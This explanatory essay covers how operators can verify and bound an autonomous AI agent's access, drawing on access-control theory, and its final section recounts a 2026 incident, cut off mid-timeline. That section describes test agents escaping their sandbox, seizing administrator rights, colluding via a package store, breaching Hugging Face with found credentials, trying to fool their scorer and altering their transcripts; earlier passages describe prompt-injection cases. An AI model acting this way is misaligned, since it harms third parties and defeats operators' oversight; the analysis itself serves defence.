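# Why operators must verify what an autonomous AI agent can access, and what they risk when they cannot

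## What an agent's access consists of and what it means to verify it

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. Businesses and individuals use agents to answer customers, sort mail, write and test software, and manage rented computers. To do this work, an agent needs access to other systems. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, grants that access and can withdraw it. Operators usually give an agent API keys, an email account, a machine on which to run code, and access to code repositories. An operator who cannot establish what these allow the agent to do does not know how much harm it could cause, or what to shut off if something goes wrong.

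The field has not settled on one definition of an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead emphasizes independence, describing agents that make decisions and act "with limited human supervision". Willison's definition is more useful for questions of access, because an agent gets its access through its tools.

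*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the operator, who picks the model and tools, sets the rules and supplies the credentials, from the user, who makes a request. In a shop's support chat, the shop is the operator and the customer is the user, while a programmer running an agent on a laptop is both.

### One tool call, from the model to the outside system

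Suppose a shop gives its support agent a tool for sending email, and the agent has to tell a customer that a parcel has left the warehouse. The shop's program first sends the model a description of the tool that gives its name and the details it needs (recipient, subject and text). The model replies with a structured request that names the tool and fills in those details. No email has been sent yet. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

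The shop's program reads the request, attaches a credential and calls the mail service. The mail service sends the message and returns a result, which the program passes back to the model. The model then either outputs another tool request or finishes. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's own servers, and the operator's program only receives a report of what ran.

A credential is data that proves to a system that its holder may act there, such as an API key, an access token or a password. The mail service uses it to decide whether to allow a request. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the rule for the most common kind of web token, which is that the server validates the token before serving the request. The server refuses with error code 401 if the token has expired or its issuer has cancelled it, and with 403 if the token is valid but its permissions do not cover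 the request.

This check does not cover the reason for the request. The mail service cannot distinguish a message the shop wanted from one the model wrote because it misread the order or because a stranger persuaded it to. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a permission such as "email.send" does not specify the task or the proper recipient. Before the program attaches the credential, the system around the model has to decide whether the message should go out. In their phrase, "the model proposes", and its decision to call a tool is no substitute for that judgement.

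When an agent has a shell, the program through which a computer takes typed commands, the operator's program no longer chooses which credential goes with which request. It runs whatever command the model has written, and that command can open a file, read a key from it and call an outside service directly.

### Keys, tokens and accounts

An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other programs call, and an API key is a string of characters that gives access to anyone who has it. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on the identity practices of early agent deployments, Fisher and Galluzzo note that such a key does not prove who is using it and typically grants broad access to a service, with no finer limits. They add that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

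An access token usually comes from a login. A person signs in to, say, a calendar service and approves the agent's request, and the service then issues a token to the agent's program. The standard for this exchange is OAuth, which Booth and colleagues describe as the primary method of authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting models to tools. An OAuth token can be much narrower than an API key because it has a lifetime and a scope, which limits the operations it permits. The sample token in Jones and Hardt lasts 3,600 seconds, but it comes with a refresh token, which the program can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. An operator may therefore see a token that expires in one hour when the agent's access can continue for months.

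Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use just as the rightful holder can. Some newer designs tie the token to a private key. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that each use then needs a fresh signature, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. This protects against copied tokens, but not against an agent that makes a bad decision while using its own token and key.

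Agents also act through accounts. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, so the agent's actions appear in the logs under a separate name. On laptops, people often run the agent under their own user account instead, which is convenient and lets the agent do everything they can do. The logs then show the agent's actions under the person's name, which makes attribution harder, meaning it is harder to establish which agent performed a recorded action and under whose authority. The same problem arises when several agents share one key, because the logs show only the key.

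An agent's access also varies in how long it lasts. A standing credential stays valid between tasks, while a short-lived one covers a single task and then expires. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes temporary delegation, which expires automatically, from direct delegation, in which the agent receives specific user permissions, and proxy delegation, which goes through an intermediary service or token. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises operators to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

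Expiry matters because the alternative is to revoke the credential, which means making it stop working at the system that accepts it. Deleting a key from the agent's settings does not revoke it, because every other copy still works.

Short-lived credentials require somebody to decide what access each task needs. This is tedious but possible for a conventional program, which does the same things every day. It is harder for an agent, which chooses its tools as it goes. Least privilege is the long-standing rule that a program or person should hold only the permissions its task needs. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to apply this rule to an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

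### What each kind of access allows

An API key for a service lets an agent do whatever that service does, such as reading a customer database or spending money on computing. The other permissions agents are usually given allow more than one would expect from their names.

An agent with access to a mailbox can read the owner's mail and usually send mail in the owner's name. It can also receive the reset messages that many services send when someone asks to replace a forgotten password, and whoever receives such a message can take control of the account. *Web password recovery* (2018) describes this risk for email addresses that have passed to a new owner. *Personal Information Leakage During Password Recovery of Internet Services* (2016) says that someone who obtains a mailbox "can actually gain access to other services as well". Anyone who knows the address can also send the agent text.

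An agent that can execute code can read anything on the machine that its user account is allowed to open. On a programmer's machine, that can include SSH keys (which log in to other computers), access tokens for the code host GitHub, saved logins for cloud services and tokens for publishing software packages (Ganesan, 2026, *Agent Authenticator*). Programs that the agent starts can read these too, and the agent's own safeguards do not observe what those programs do.

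A code repository holds a program's source code and its history. Read access exposes the code and any secrets left in it. Write access matters more because other people and machines later run the code. Colleagues download it, servers deploy it, and automated jobs test each change, sometimes with their own credentials. If the agent can also publish packages (components that other programmers install), its changes can run on the computers of people who have never heard of the operator.

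### Issued, reachable and used access

Issued access is the credentials and permissions that the operator deliberately gave the agent. Reachable access is everything the agent could get to by using its issued access, including credentials it could find or create. For example, an operator might issue an agent access to a single mailbox. If that mailbox receives password resets for a cloud account, and the account can create new API keys, then the agent's reachable access includes the mailbox, the account and the keys.

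One way to work this out is with an account access graph, a method that Pöhn and colleagues presented in 2022. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) applies it to real users' accounts. The graph has a node for each account and each way of logging in. An "and" joins things a person needs together, such as a password and a code from a phone, while an "or" joins alternatives, such as a password or a reset email.

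The same idea gives reachable access a fairly exact meaning. Let R₀ be the issued set. R₁ is R₀ plus everything that some combination of items in R₀ is enough to open. R₂ extends R₁ in the same way, and so on until a round adds nothing. The final set is the reachable access. In the mailbox example, if the cloud account also requires a code from a phone in the owner's pocket, the agent lacks one of the items it needs and the path stops there. But if the owner once saved the backup codes in a text file, and the agent has a shell on the same machine, the path is open again, although no single grant looks alarming.

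Few operators could draw the whole graph. The 2024 study could not examine every mailbox that people used for account recovery, so it assumed the worst case and rated the security of the ones it could not examine as "low". An operator who cannot see what an account leads to can likewise count whatever may lie behind it as reachable. The result is an upper bound on what could happen, not a forecast of what the agent will do, and the agent may never find most of the paths.

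Used access is what the agent has actually touched, and logs record it. Comparing it with issued access shows which permissions the agent has never used, and these are candidates for removal. The comparison also shows any access that the agent has used but nobody issued, which means the agent found a path the operator did not plan. But there may be other unplanned paths that the agent has not tried, and these appear in neither the operator's list of grants nor the logs.

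Reachable access can also change without anyone noticing. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that an organisation approves to read a calendar and that later gains access to email, files or payments as someone adds tools. Nobody has installed new code, and the original approval still looks correct on paper.

### What counts as verification

Verifying an agent's access means checking it in the systems that grant it, such as the mail provider, the cloud account, the code host and the machine's operating system. These systems accept or refuse the agent's requests, so their settings determine what it can access, while any other source only describes that access.

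A configuration file is one such description. It records what somebody meant to grant when they wrote it. If the file lists mail access as "read-only" but the agent's token permits sending, the mail provider will still let the agent send. Instruction files for the model are even weaker. Pirch and colleagues examined agents that keep their identity, tool descriptions and security guidance in text files. They class these files as suggestions that cannot enforce anything, because the guidance works only through the model and later text can override it.

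An agent's own account of its access may be incomplete. A model receives each tool's description and results, but Anthropic states that it never receives the code behind the tool. The agent can therefore list its tools, but it may not have seen what the key behind each one permits. Its account may also be wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that language models produce plausible answers when their knowledge runs out, and that some AI systems have given false information. Its guidance therefore recommends independent monitoring that checks agents' reports against system logs, and regular comparison of the register of agents with the agents actually running.

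Ganesan applies the same distinction to records of the agent's actions. In this design, which has not yet been implemented, a separate process signs a record of every action that uses a credential. Actions that don't use one, such as edits to local files, are labeled "runtime-reported" because the only evidence for them comes from the software that runs the agent.

An operator can check with the granting system by reading a token's scope and expiry date on the service's settings page, or by sending a harmless test request that ought to fail. A 403 response is good evidence that the token does not currently permit that operation. Both methods require a credential the operator already knows about, so neither will find a forgotten key in an old log file. An operator can therefore confirm issued access fairly directly, but has to search for reachable access path by path and may have to settle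 for the upper bound. The results belong in an access inventory, the operator's standing record of each agent's credentials.

### Four ways harm arises

The Australian Signals Directorate writes that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" that agents can introduce. The routes from access to harm described in its guidance fall into four groups.

The agent may err. It misreads a vague instruction, or fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible, and deletes the wrong records.

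An agent may follow instructions that an outsider has planted in material it reads, as if its operator had given them. This is called prompt injection. The guidance gives the example of a phishing email that gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. The outsider doesn't need a credential because the agent uses its own.

An agent may exceed its task without anyone tricking it. An agent told to maximize a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts, which serves the goal as written. NIST adds that an agent pursuing a goal may exploit a security flaw or pick up orphaned credentials, which still work though nobody manages them. This behavior can be hard to distinguish from an error using logs alone, because in both cases the logs show a valid credential used for an action nobody wanted.

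Someone may also steal the agent's credentials. According to the guidance, theft is easy when secrets never change, when several agents share them, or when their owners protect them poorly. The thief can then act under the agent's name without using the agent. Switching the agent off prevents it from making further mistakes, but it doesn't stop jobs the agent has left running or a thief who has copied its credentials. The stolen credentials work until the operator revokes them, and the operator can revoke only the credentials it knows about.

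## What access-control theory says about access nobody has checked

Access control is the part of computer security that governs which people and programs may use which files, machines and services. Its main ideas date from the 1970s, when many people shared one computer and a mistake in one user's program could expose or destroy another user's work. Two of those ideas, least privilege and the confused deputy, explain why unchecked access is dangerous. Later work shows when it is possible to determine what a program could reach and when it is impossible.

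### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing systems that protect information. The best known is least privilege. One reason they gave for it is that a program with few privileges can do little damage when it goes wrong. Another is that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. If an operator gives twelve agents the same all-purpose key and a customer's record disappears, investigators have to examine all twelve.

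"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" recommends that a system start with no access and add permissions one at a time, because mistakes that allow access may stay hidden. If a system wrongly refuses a request, somebody soon complains, but if it wrongly allows one, work goes on as usual. This partly explains how agents end up with too much access. An operator learns which permissions an agent lacks because its tasks fail, but nothing alerts the operator to the ones it doesn't need.

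Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that a list of current permissions doesn't show everything a user could access. To answer their question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?", an investigator checks whether O'Hara may open the file, then whether O'Hara may change the list of people who can open it, then whether O'Hara may change who controls that list, and so on. The first check establishes issued access. In the later checks, the investigator is looking for reachable access, which is harder because ruling it out requires showing that no path exists.

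### Hardy's compiler

The idea of the confused deputy comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file for it to write debugging information to.

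Tymshare's staff also wanted to know which language features people used, so they changed the compiler to record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory, including BILL, the company's billing records.

A customer learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and opened the file. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and the company lost them.

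Every part of the system had worked as its designers intended. The code that wrote the debugging file was originally correct, but Hardy argues that it became wrong when the staff added the license. To foresee the trouble, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and "no way to keep them apart". The compiler was a confused deputy because it acted for others but could not match each request to the right authority.

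The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could not refuse to write to SYSX, because somebody might have a legitimate reason to put output there. A special rule for BILL would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, which would have prevented this accident, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file were also growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

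Security researchers call the compiler's license an example of ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to any request a program makes, without the program specifying which permission it is using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a ticket for STAT, and the customer would supply one for the debugging file. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no ticket for it, so typing its name would not make the compiler write to it.

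### Why an agent is a confused deputy

An agent that holds credentials and reads text from strangers is in the compiler's position. Surapani and colleagues trace a case in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains a request for payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits that the original task only involved reading. The finance agent's tool makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service correctly identifies the caller, but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

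The stranger corresponds to Tymshare's customer, the email text corresponds to the file name, and the operator's credential corresponds to the home files license. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, summarizes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

Surapani and colleagues also point out how agents differ from older programs. An agent's choices depend on the wording of what it reads and can vary from one run to the next. Its authority may come from several people and programs, and the hostile request arrives inside an ordinary document. These differences make the problem harder to repair. Tymshare's programmers could have searched the compiler for every line that opened a file, but there is no comparable list of places to inspect in an agent, because any text it reads could affect any later tool call.

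*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy more narrowly, as an agent that uses its own permission to access a resource for a legitimate user who lacks that permission. In its example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent that can open it for everybody's salaries, and the agent shows them. This definition suits a company whose agent serves many people. It fits the invoice case less well, because the user there may have the right to make payments, and the person without that right is the stranger who wrote the email. In both cases, though, the outcome depends on the agent's permissions when it should depend on those of whoever made the request.

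Capabilities would help with agents too. If an agent has a ticket for one folder and nothing else, an email that mentions the payroll system gives it no way in. But Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this approach throughout, and they warn that a ticket for a whole email service still permits too much. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a capability system for agents and proves a limit on such systems. A monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks to a destination that the agent may use and outsiders can see. For instance, a support agent that must email customers can include one customer's address in a reply to another, so something besides narrow permissions has to check its messages.

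### A question with no general answer

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no general procedure can settle Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara.

They described a protection system as a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a person or program that can act) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out simple operations that add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. In one of their examples, Sam creates and owns two files, Code and Data, then gives Joe the right to run Code and to read Data.

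Their "safety question" asks whether, from a given starting table, any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that did not have it before. To show that no algorithm can always answer this, they built a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject in the table stands for one square of the tape, and its rights over itself record the symbol on that square and whether the machine is currently there. Each command carries out one step of the machine's program, and a certain right appears in a cell that lacked it exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could answer every safety question could therefore predict, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

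The theorem rules out a single method that works for every system, but Harrison and colleagues stress that it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. They found an algorithm that decides safety for systems in which each command performs a single operation, although they considered such systems too simple to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard that simple case is, but the error does not affect the main theorem.

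Real computers are finite, so a program could in principle try every possible table, but this could take too long to be practical. Harrison and colleagues showed that even when commands cannot create anything new, the problem belongs to a class for which every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the table.

They also explain that getting a useful answer to the question means leaving out the subjects one trusts. A file's owner can always give others access to it, so almost every system is unsafe if the owner counts as a possible source of leaks. For an agent, this means leaving out the administrator who could issue it another key, while keeping the agent, the strangers whose text it reads and any automated jobs it can trigger.

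### Systems that somebody can check

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, described a protection system, later known as the take-grant model, for which the question can be answered quickly. Bishop sets out its rules in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. The model is a diagram with a point for each subject and object, and arrows labeled with rights. Besides ordinary rights such as reading and writing, there are two special ones, "take" and "grant". A subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right that thing has. A subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new points and remove rights. Rights can't change in any other way.

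For Alice ever to be able to read a certain file, somebody or something must already have the right to read it, and a suitable chain of take and grant arrows must connect that holder to Alice. Bishop gives the exact conditions for the chain. A program can test them in time proportional to the number of points and arrows in the diagram, even if subjects can create any number of new objects.

A second test, equally fast, determines whether Alice could get the right without any of its original owners granting it to her. Bishop calls this stealing. This test is usually more relevant for an agent, because the operator doesn't plan to give the agent the payroll password and wants to know whether it could get the password anyway. A shell on a machine that stores readable keys works much like a take right over that machine.

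Bishop separates the movement of rights from the movement of information. A person shown a confidential document learns its contents without getting the right to open it. The model therefore has additional rules for information, including one for when a subject writes to a shared mailbox that another subject reads. The difference matters for agents because an agent can expose a customer list by copying it into a public repository, without changing anyone's permissions.

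The take-grant model is easier to check because its rules are few and fixed, whereas Harrison and colleagues let the designer write any commands. Bishop reviews several results for models between these two. When nothing can be deleted, an algorithm can decide safety if each command tests for only one right, but no algorithm can if commands may test for two. Safety is also decidable in a class of systems where a new subject never has more rights than its creator and types of subject cannot create one another in a cycle.

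Whether anyone can check a system's access therefore depends heavily on the rules its designers chose. An operator can choose rules that make an agent's access easier to check. The rules might prevent the agent from creating a credential stronger than its own and give any helper agent it starts only part of its permissions. The operator can also keep the connections between systems few enough to write down. Intuition is a poor substitute for this work because even simple protection rules, as Jones and colleagues observed, "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways", which lets attackers find routes that informal arguments miss.

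Bishop calls a model "safe" if its rules never allow the wrong transfer of rights, but calls a real system "secure" only if it also matches a safe model. An operator's diagram can pass every test even if it omits a key that is still on a disk.

### Calculating what an agent can reach

For a fixed set of systems, an operator can calculate reachable access by starting with the issued credentials, adding whatever they open, and repeating this with each addition until nothing new appears. Mathematicians call the result a closure.

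Spera (2026) formalizes this in *Safety is Non-Compositional* by writing each connection as a rule (S, T), which means that anyone who has everything in set S can get everything in set T. The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and, for every rule (S, T), contains T if it contains S. If there are n items in total, applying the rules repeatedly produces cl(A) in at most n rounds. An efficient program takes time proportional to n + mk, where m is the number of rules and k is the maximum number of items a rule can require.

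This avoids the undecidability result because the list of items is finite and the calculation never removes anything the agent has gained. If an account can create unlimited new keys, the operator enters "any key this account can create" as a single item. Adding a credential or a rule never shrinks the closure, so counting doubtful connections as real gives an upper bound, but leaving out a real connection can make the answer too small.

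An invented company gives an agent four things: a mailbox, a read-only key for the billing service, a shell on the build machine (the computer that turns source code into finished software), and write access to one code repository. Each makes sense for the agent's job. The company also has a payroll system, an account with a domain registrar (the firm through which it holds its internet address), and the production database and servers that run the service its customers use.

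| System | How the agent reaches it |
|---|---|
| Mailbox | Issued by the operator |
| Billing service | Issued by the operator, read-only |
| Build machine | Issued by the operator, with a shell |
| Code repository | Issued by the operator, with write access |
| Production database | A file on the build machine contains its key |
| Production servers | The repository's automation deploys new code to them |
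| Payroll system | Its password resets go to the mailbox |
| Domain registrar | Its password resets go to the mailbox |

The calculation starts with the four issued systems. The next round uses the connections in the table to add the other four. If those lead to no new systems, the following round adds nothing and the calculation ends at eight. The read-only billing key leads to no other system, so in this example its limits work as intended. A real company might need more rounds, because whoever controls its domain can usually redirect its email, including password resets for accounts that never used the agent's mailbox.

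The calculation also shows which changes would help without taking away any of the four things the agent was issued. Suppose payroll requires a code from the finance manager's phone before it accepts a reset. The agent doesn't have the phone, so the total falls to seven. This applies another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, which holds that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. If a colleague must approve each deployment, the total falls to six, and moving the database key off the build machine brings it to five.

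### What an incomplete list does to an estimate of loss

Suppose the four issued systems are worth $20,000 to the company, in the sense that this is what it would lose if an incident ruined all of them. All eight are worth $2 million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each month of an incident, whether through an error, a planted instruction or a stolen key, and that the incident ruins everything within reach. The expected monthly loss is the probability multiplied by the value:

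- for the four issued systems, 0.01 × $20,000 = $200;
- for the eight reachable systems, 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,000.

An operator who looks only at the list of grants calculates $200, which is too low by a factor of 100. Checking the calculation would not reveal the mistake, because the probability and the value of the four systems are both correct.

An operator who can list all eight systems has an upper limit on the loss even without knowing the probability of an incident. Even if an incident were certain, a single one that stays within those systems could cost at most $2 million. An operator who knows that the probability is exactly 1% but cannot list what the agent reaches has no such limit, because a system missing from the list could be worth more than any figure the operator proposes. The operator could fall back on the value of the whole company, but that figure would be the same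 for every agent, so it would not help the operator decide which one to restrict. It would also leave out harm to customers and other outsiders.

### Permissions that are harmless one by one

An operator who lists every system can still miss what the agent could do by combining them. The build machine's key lets the agent read the customer database, and the mailbox lets it send email. Together, they let it email customer records to a stranger. The operator can include this in the closure by adding "customer records outside the company" as another item, with a rule that requires both the database and the mailbox.

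In 2026 several writers developed this point for agents. In Spera's smallest example, two agents each have one harmless capability, and a rule makes the two capabilities together produce a forbidden one. Each agent passes a safety check on its own, but the two fail when checked together. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), applies this to a telecommunications company, where a billing agent and a payment agent are each safe alone but can reach a forbidden capability when joined.

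Spera also examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that depended jointly on several others. The figure shows that such dependencies are common in ordinary tool use, but it doesn't measure how many are dangerous. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine permissions, and presents the formal treatment for agents as new.

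Information can combine in the same way. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant with access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts. The assistant may combine them to infer a relationship that none of the four sources discloses.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) makes the broadest version of the argument. Parisel holds that least privilege, which covers what one identity can access, is too narrow for agents because they pass work to one another, approve one another's requests and write files that other agents read. Parisel proposes adding "least autonomy", which also covers what an agent could bring about through the agents it can influence. One agent can influence another if it can write somewhere the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent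 it can influence, directly or through a chain. This is again a closure, but over agents rather than credentials.

Almost every agent in a large company might influence almost every other by some route, so Parisel counts only links that span a large enough distance. The distance between two actions is F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth, in the company's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both actions' resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. In Parisel's invented company, finance and engineering both belong to a division one level below the top, so D is 1. F is 1.75, which makes the distance about 0.22. Operations and the corporate division share only the company itself, so D is 0 and the distance is 0.875. The company sets its threshold for a link at the finance–engineering distance and allows no single agent a span of more than 0.5.

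One case in the example shows what reviewing each permission separately would miss. One agent needs approval for a release, and a second agent decides whether to approve it after reading evidence from a queue. The first agent can write to that queue. Both agents are within the limit of 0.5, and both permissions look reasonable, since one agent submits evidence and the other makes decisions. Together, the permissions let the first agent write the evidence for its own approval. Parisel classes this as a form of "collusion", although the test is based only on permissions and doesn't require either agent to intend anything.

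Nobody has yet tested the theory on a real organisation's permissions. Parisel acknowledges that it ignores the order and timing of actions, and that it assigns zero distance between reading a resource and deleting it. Parisel describes it as a conservative screen that identifies arrangements for people to review, and says that a positive result is no evidence that anyone has carried out the sequence. The calculation starts from the actions assigned to each agent, so it would miss the forgotten database key on the build machine until somebody found it. An operator who doesn't know what an agent can access therefore has to work out the closure over credentials first.

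### Does it matter if the extra access is rarely used?

All of these methods consider what an agent could do, and an operator may object that agents seldom do it. Many permissions go unused, and an agent that summarizes invoices may never look for a database key. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security specialist Schneier (2010) criticizes this style of reasoning in general. He complains that "possibilistic thinking" has replaced estimating probabilities, and that it leads to bad decisions and bad security. He adds that by focusing on extreme but improbable risks, it neglects the benefits of the risky activity.

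The objection is right about the $20,000 figure, which assumes that any incident destroys all eight systems. Let q be the chance that an incident spreads from the four issued systems to the other four, which account for the remaining $1.98 million. Assuming for simplicity that it spreads to all of them or to none, the expected monthly loss is 0.01 × ($20,000 + q × $1,980,000).

| Chance that an incident spreads (q) | Expected monthly loss |
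|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1% | $398 |
| 10% | $2,180 |
| 100% | $20,000 |

If only one incident in a hundred spreads, the true figure is about $400. That is far closer to the operator's first estimate than to the worst case, but the extra access still roughly doubles the expected loss. An operator with a sound estimate of q should use it, and may reasonably decide that some paths can wait.

That estimate is hard to make. A record of what the agent did last year is weak evidence, because Saltzer and Schroeder noted that unwanted access paths "will not be noticed during normal use", since normal work doesn't include attempts to use them. Tymshare's customers could have run the compiler for years without damaging the billing file, and the record would have shown no problem until someone typed the file's name. A stranger who plants instructions in an email will also look for the valuable path,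 even if ordinary tasks rarely use it. And the operator can't estimate q for a particular path, or the value of what it leads to, without knowing that the path exists.

Rare use also makes unneeded access easier to remove. The agent in the example never needs to receive payroll's password resets, and sending them to a different mailbox would take a few minutes. Removing the shell on the build machine is harder to justify because it would stop some of the agent's work. The operator has to weigh the benefits that Schneier says worst-case thinking leaves out, and it may be better to keep the shell and move the database key elsewhere. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for such decisions by offering their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They asked designers who broke one to make sure that the resulting trouble is "accounted for or is unimportant".

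## Incidents in which agents used access in ways their operators did not expect

It is hard to estimate how often incidents spread beyond the systems an operator gave an agent, but several organisations published accounts of this in 2026. The fullest concerns an incident that July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### One credential for many agents

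OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release, could attack software. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct route to the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its products carry. The agents could still install software from an internal package store, which ran a program called Artifactory. Many workloads in OpenAI's research environment shared one credential for that store, according to its August 2026 technical report.

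OpenAI issued the credential so that agents could fetch packages, but it also let them leave files that other agents could read. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking for it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. They did this with the credential they had been given and exploited no flaw. Bishop distinguishes moving rights from moving information, and here only information moved, which was enough for agents that were supposed to work alone to pass on whatever they learned.

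By 26 May agents were also using a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden connections. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run used another, previously unknown flaw to give the shared credential administrator rights, then created administrator accounts. OpenAI's list of the access it had granted would still have shown one low-level credential. An operator could have assumed that agents might take over the store and asked what they could reach from there, even though no operator could have predicted the exact path.

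### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The store was not one of the test's targets, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes this alert among the warnings OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The decision is easier to understand because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so a responder who doesn't know which systems the test covers can learn little from an alert about hacking.

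The agents kept their administrator access for another week, until their own traffic overloaded the store late on 4 July. Responders repairing it on 5 July found an account and repositories that nobody had authorised. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, they brought a rebuilt store online, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the route to administrator rights. Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

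The revocation covered the credentials OpenAI knew about, but the agents had other means of access. On 8 July they reached the internet again through the rebuilt store. On 9 July the store issued them access tokens that were valid for a year and required no login, though they failed to turn these into administrator rights. In the closure calculation, OpenAI had removed one item from the starting set, but other rules still produced the same access.

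### Other people's credentials

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises studying the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. On 8 July, one agent set up a message board, which about 1,200 agents used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They needed only the permissions required to install packages. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

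Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them and thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how it worked. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers and copy four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services.

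OpenAI's agents exceeded their task without an outsider tricking them. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and joined in anyway. Many joined in response to requests from other agents. This resembles prompt injection, except that the messages came from agents under the same operator. For Hugging Face, the same events were a theft of credentials. METR also found that some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts.

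Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that the intruders were its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

### Twenty-two administrator accounts

OpenAI found out because agents were also attacking its own systems. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and responders began to stop the tests five and a half hours later.

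| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The tool raises an alert about roles belonging to the package store |
| 14:43 | Agents use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine on which the store runs |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
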